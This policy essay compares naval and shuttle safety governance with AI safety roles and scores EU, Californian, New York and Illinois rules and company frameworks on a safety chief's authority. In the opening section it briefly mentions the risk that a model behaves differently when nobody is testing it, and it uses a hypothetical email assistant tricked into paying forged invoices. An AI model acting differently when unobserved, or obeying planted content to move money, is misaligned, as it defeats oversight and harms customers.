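*Safety arrangements in the Navy and shuttle programmes, with possible equivalents.*

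The comparison is weakest in the evidence that reviewers can demand. A Navy inspector can check a pipe joint against a known standard for metal under pressure. No equally reliable test shows that an AI model will never help someone build a weapon, or that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A company that required SUBSAFE-style proof of general safety would either release nothing or accept paperwork that proved very little.

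A narrow scope makes this easier. The company with the email assistant could certify only the parts that can move money. It might require that no email, whatever it contains, can trigger a payment above 200 dollars without the customer's confirmation. Engineers can build that limit into ordinary software and test it, even if they do not fully understand the model. But Thresher shows the risk of holding everything else to lower standards, and the assistant could still leak a customer's medical letters.

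The Navy is also the only customer for its submarines, so a shipyard cannot skip certification and sell the boat to someone else. If an AI company delays a model for three months, a competitor may release a similar one first. A safety chief's veto would then do more commercial harm, and executives would have more reason to weaken that authority.

Outside verification might help with this pressure. The Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre, checks Air Force launches from design to countdown and writes a formal letter when a rocket is ready. The Columbia investigators cite failure rates of 2.9 percent for launches with this kind of review and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. However, the figures come from the Aerospace Corporation itself, and the Air Force may have used more reliable rockets. An AI company that paid for its own verifier would recreate the problem NASA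 had, unless a regulator or a group of companies controlled the money.

AI also changes faster than submarines do. A safety chief who began an eight-year term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would be about halfway through it, and much of the technical knowledge she started with would be out of date. But SUBSAFE's 37 early changes suggest that strict rules do not have to stay the same for years. A company could revise its tests every few months and still require the same independent person to approve each exception.

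The Navy's training is probably the easiest part to copy. An AI company could have new engineers spend a day studying the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, including the test logs and the messages people sent at the time. It could then ask them when they would have stopped the test and whom they would have called.

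## What laws and company frameworks now require of AI safety roles

Under the main AI laws and codes in force in late 2026, or about to take effect, the largest developers write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and each company mostly decides who will carry it out. No AI law gives a safety chief an eight-year term or sole authority to waive a safety rule. The European Union's code of practice is the most specific about roles, but signing it is voluntary.

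### Four responsibilities in Europe

The EU's AI Act has special rules for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to follow them. Companies may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. From then on, the Commission could demand information about a model or order its recall.

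The code's eighth commitment divides responsibility for "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, into four parts.

| Responsibility | Work | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company handles risk | A board committee or independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
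| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check it | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

*How the EU code divides responsibility for systemic risk.*

A company that follows all the suggestions can presume it has met this part of the code, but it may propose a different structure. Under the same scheme, the email assistant's head of product would own the risk that a forged invoice triggers a payment, and a chief risk officer with no launch targets would check how he managed that risk.

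The code separates monitoring from research. In 2026, OpenAI put both safety and research under one executive. She could be responsible for the risks under the code, but she would not fit its description of the person who monitors them. OpenAI could give the monitoring to someone else or argue that its own structure works equally well.

The board must also oversee how staff, money, information and computing power are allocated to the people with these responsibilities. The amounts only have to be "appropriate", so a team that is short of computing power would still have to argue about how much it needs. But the company's report on each model must describe the resources its evaluators received, so the Commission can compare them across companies.

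The code is less specific about who makes the final decision. A company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and it must report how it reached that decision. But the code gives the monitoring executive no explicit right to stop a release, and it has no rule for resolving a disagreement between that executive and the head of research.

It has no rule about vacancies or handovers either, although its preamble warns that information about the lead-up to an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Companies must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing a model, and keep track of key decisions. They do not have to gather the records of those decisions in one place until the Commission requests them. A new safety chief might therefore not know where most of the records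 are, even if the set is complete.

The regulator has also had staffing problems. When they finished in 2025, the experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also said its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow the latest developments in AI.

### Publishing a framework without staffing it

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, sets stricter rules for "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

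The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a framework covering ten subjects. Only one directly concerns how a company organises its safety work: "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could probably satisfy this with a paragraph about a safety committee, even if the committee had no budget or power to delay a release.

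A company must follow the framework it publishes, so the promises in it are enforceable. For example, a framework might require a head of preparedness to review every release. If the company leaves that post empty for ten months and releases models without the review, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But if the framework mentions only "appropriate governance", an empty post probably breaks no rule.

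This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise a company to promise less. A company can also delete a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The embarrassment of explaining the change may deter a company more than the fine, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act's internal governance clause is nearly the same as SB 53's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires each large developer to name a main contact and two substitutes to answer government questions.

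The New York law requires a company to name only its major owners and these contacts. The contacts need not be safety staff, so a company could name three lawyers who have never tested a model. The company must update its filing when the information changes materially, so the state should learn if the main contact leaves, but the law does not require the departing contact to brief a successor. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which could eventually cover staffing.

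Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require annual outside audits, when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Starting in January 2027, developers must file contact details and ownership information. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Neither of the other state laws requires an outsider to check whether safety leaders have any power. The Illinois act doesn't define empowerment, but an auditor could use the Justice Department's test for compliance staff and look for a release that the company stopped or changed because its safety leaders objected.

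The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, although the company may forbid copying and make the auditor read documents on its premises. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the company chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

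### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to prove it.

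If the company dismisses her and she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also grant temporary relief during the case, which might let her return to work, though the fired inspectors general got no such relief.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported the concern and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it does not have to share an accusation with the officer or director accused. A safety engineer whose manager ignores her can therefore still reach the board, even if her reporting line ends with the head of research.

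These rules work best when the company has made precise promises. Suppose an engineer learns that her company has cut safety testing from six weeks to one. She may not be able to identify a specific danger, because the missing tests were meant to look for one. But if the company had promised six weeks in its published framework, she could report a violation of the law. With a vaguer framework, she might have nothing concrete to report.

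In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the internal channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights but considered the protections inadequate overall. An analysis by the California Legislature notes that amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, although companies often hire outsiders to test their models by attacking them. The new protections also exclude engineers whose jobs do not include safety, but California's general whistleblower law still covers them if they report a violation.

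New York lawmakers dropped whistleblower protection and outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, bans retaliation and provides for an internal reporting channel, much like California's law. It lacks California's special rules on the burden of proof and temporary relief. The EU code lists a ban on retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture, though EU law protects whistleblowers separately.

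None of this prevents a company from closing a safety team for commercial reasons. Whistleblower protection may not help a researcher who loses her team in an ordinary reorganisation, because it applies to employees who have reported something and she may never have had anything to report.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the company's fifth version in less than five months, so anyone comparing company frameworks has to check the dates. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in its previous policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared the final decision on a model's safeguards with the chief executive, oversaw resources for the policy, and received anonymous reports of violations.

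Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has real authority but may not be very independent. In 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A senior scientist is well placed to understand the risks, and a co-founder may find it easier than other employees to disagree with the chief executive. But under the EU code, someone who runs research is a better fit for owning risks than for monitoring them.

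Anthropic has also added a check on decisions to proceed that rest partly on "marginal risk", meaning how much danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Under version 3.0, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve such decisions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The trust is a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The rule makes sense because a company that wants to release a dangerous model can conveniently argue that its competitors already do the same.

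Other changes may have weakened the officer's position. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. An officer who wants to delay a release therefore has fewer fixed rules to cite and must rely more on persuasion.

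Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the policy may therefore not be enforceable as part of the framework California requires, though the law also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 assigns the Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence on a model and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The board, which has a safety and security committee, can reverse that decision. This order of authority is clear, but the group can only advise, and the board can intervene only if it learns of a disagreement in time.

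The 2026 reorganisation may not have changed the advisory group's formal powers, even if the people who prepare its evidence now work for someone responsible for finishing a model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less precise. The February 2025 version, which the company revised that September, gave three internal councils as examples of "appropriate" bodies to approve the response when a model nears a dangerous capability. Several councils may have more expertise than one officer, but an employee who wants to object needs to know which council will decide.

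### Scoring the texts

The table scores each text on the five parts of a mandate, plus removal protection and handover. A score of 2 means the text gives a specific answer that an outsider could check. A score of 1 means it covers only part of the matter or leaves the main choice to the company. A dash marks a blank.

| Text | Scope | Decision rights | Access and resources | Reporting line | Measure of success | Removal protection | Handover |
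|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, July 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| California SB 53 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| New York RAISE Act | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic, versions 2.2 and 3.4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | – |

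*Scores for the versions shown. Anthropic's scores for officers and reporting rest on version 2.2, and Illinois's score for removal protection rests on the engrossed bill. Later versions of the company frameworks could score differently.*

The EU code scores 2 for its reporting line. It requires assurance reports to go to the board or a similar independent body, assigns oversight to a committee, and bars the monitoring executive from research and product management. An outsider could check all of this with an organisation chart and the committee's minutes. If the code required only a "suitable" reporting line, it would score 1. Being voluntary doesn't lower its score, because the scores measure how specific a text is, not whether it can be enforced.

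SB 53 scores 1 for removal protection, meaning limits on who may dismiss an oversight officer, for what reasons and by what procedure. The law forbids dismissal in retaliation for a protected report, but it lets the employee's usual manager dismiss them for any lawful reason without a board vote. The American rule for investment funds would score 2 because a fund's board must approve the removal of its chief compliance officer.

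For handover, a text gets 1 if it requires the company to keep or publish a record of particular safety decisions and the reasons for them. The Illinois text gets 1 because the auditor must explain any departure from the rules, and the company must keep the full report for as long as a model is in use plus five years. None of the seven texts gets 2, which would require something like the briefing that British banks give an incoming manager.

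Adding up each row would be misleading, because a safety chief with no decision rights would gain little from a perfect score for scope. A few of the scores are also debatable. For example, an auditor's assessment of "empowerment" could cover a safety chief's budget, which would give Illinois a 1 for resources.

### The case against fixing roles in law

Critics could reasonably worry that companies would create the required posts and change nothing else, since much of the paperwork is already available in a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has a section on responsibilities, resources and risk culture that draws on the EU code. The template could save a small company weeks of work, but a careless company could insert a few names and then ignore it.

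American companies responded similarly to vague anti-discrimination law, by setting up procedures that satisfied courts without necessarily changing what happened at work. A more specific law would not completely solve this problem, because a company can hire a chief risk officer and then ignore her. Checking how the company uses the post would help. An Illinois auditor could choose ten releases and find out when the safety chief received the test results, what she recommended and what happened next. Whether auditors will be this thorough is unknown, since the first audits are more than a year away.

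Law also changes more slowly than AI. The EU code's lead drafters expected its strictest rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the law's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, including many no longer among the most advanced. If a legislature had specified a safety team's methods in 2023, it would probably have chosen tests that are useless today.

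This is a good reason to keep technical details out of a law, or to make them easy to update. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Rules about authority should go out of date more slowly. For example, a rule that the person who checks a release cannot also be responsible for launching it does not depend on how a model works, and it would have been sensible in 2016.

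Rules about authority can still be too rigid for small companies. A start-up with 12 employees may not have anyone to spare for an independent monitoring post, so the EU code gives small companies simpler options. A law that required a central safety team could also discourage companies from trying other useful arrangements, such as placing specialists inside research groups, where they may notice problems earlier. The law could instead require that one person have the authority to hold a release and let the company decide where other safety staff work.

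A legally required AI safety chief might become a convenient scapegoat. Many compliance officers worry about personal liability for failures they lacked the power to prevent, and the safety chief could end up in the same position. Colleagues might also take less care, assuming that safety was now the chief's job. The three state laws penalise the company instead of fining individuals, with a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations in New York and in the engrossed Illinois bill.

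The EU code makes scapegoating less likely by holding the heads of research and products responsible for the risks they create. But it divides responsibility into four kinds, so each person may assume that someone else has dealt with a problem, much as engineers and ethics specialists each expect the other to update the documentation. A law could address both problems by requiring a signed record whenever an executive overrules the safety chief. If the email assistant later paid a forged invoice, investigators would know whether the safety chief had objected and who had decided to release the assistant anyway.
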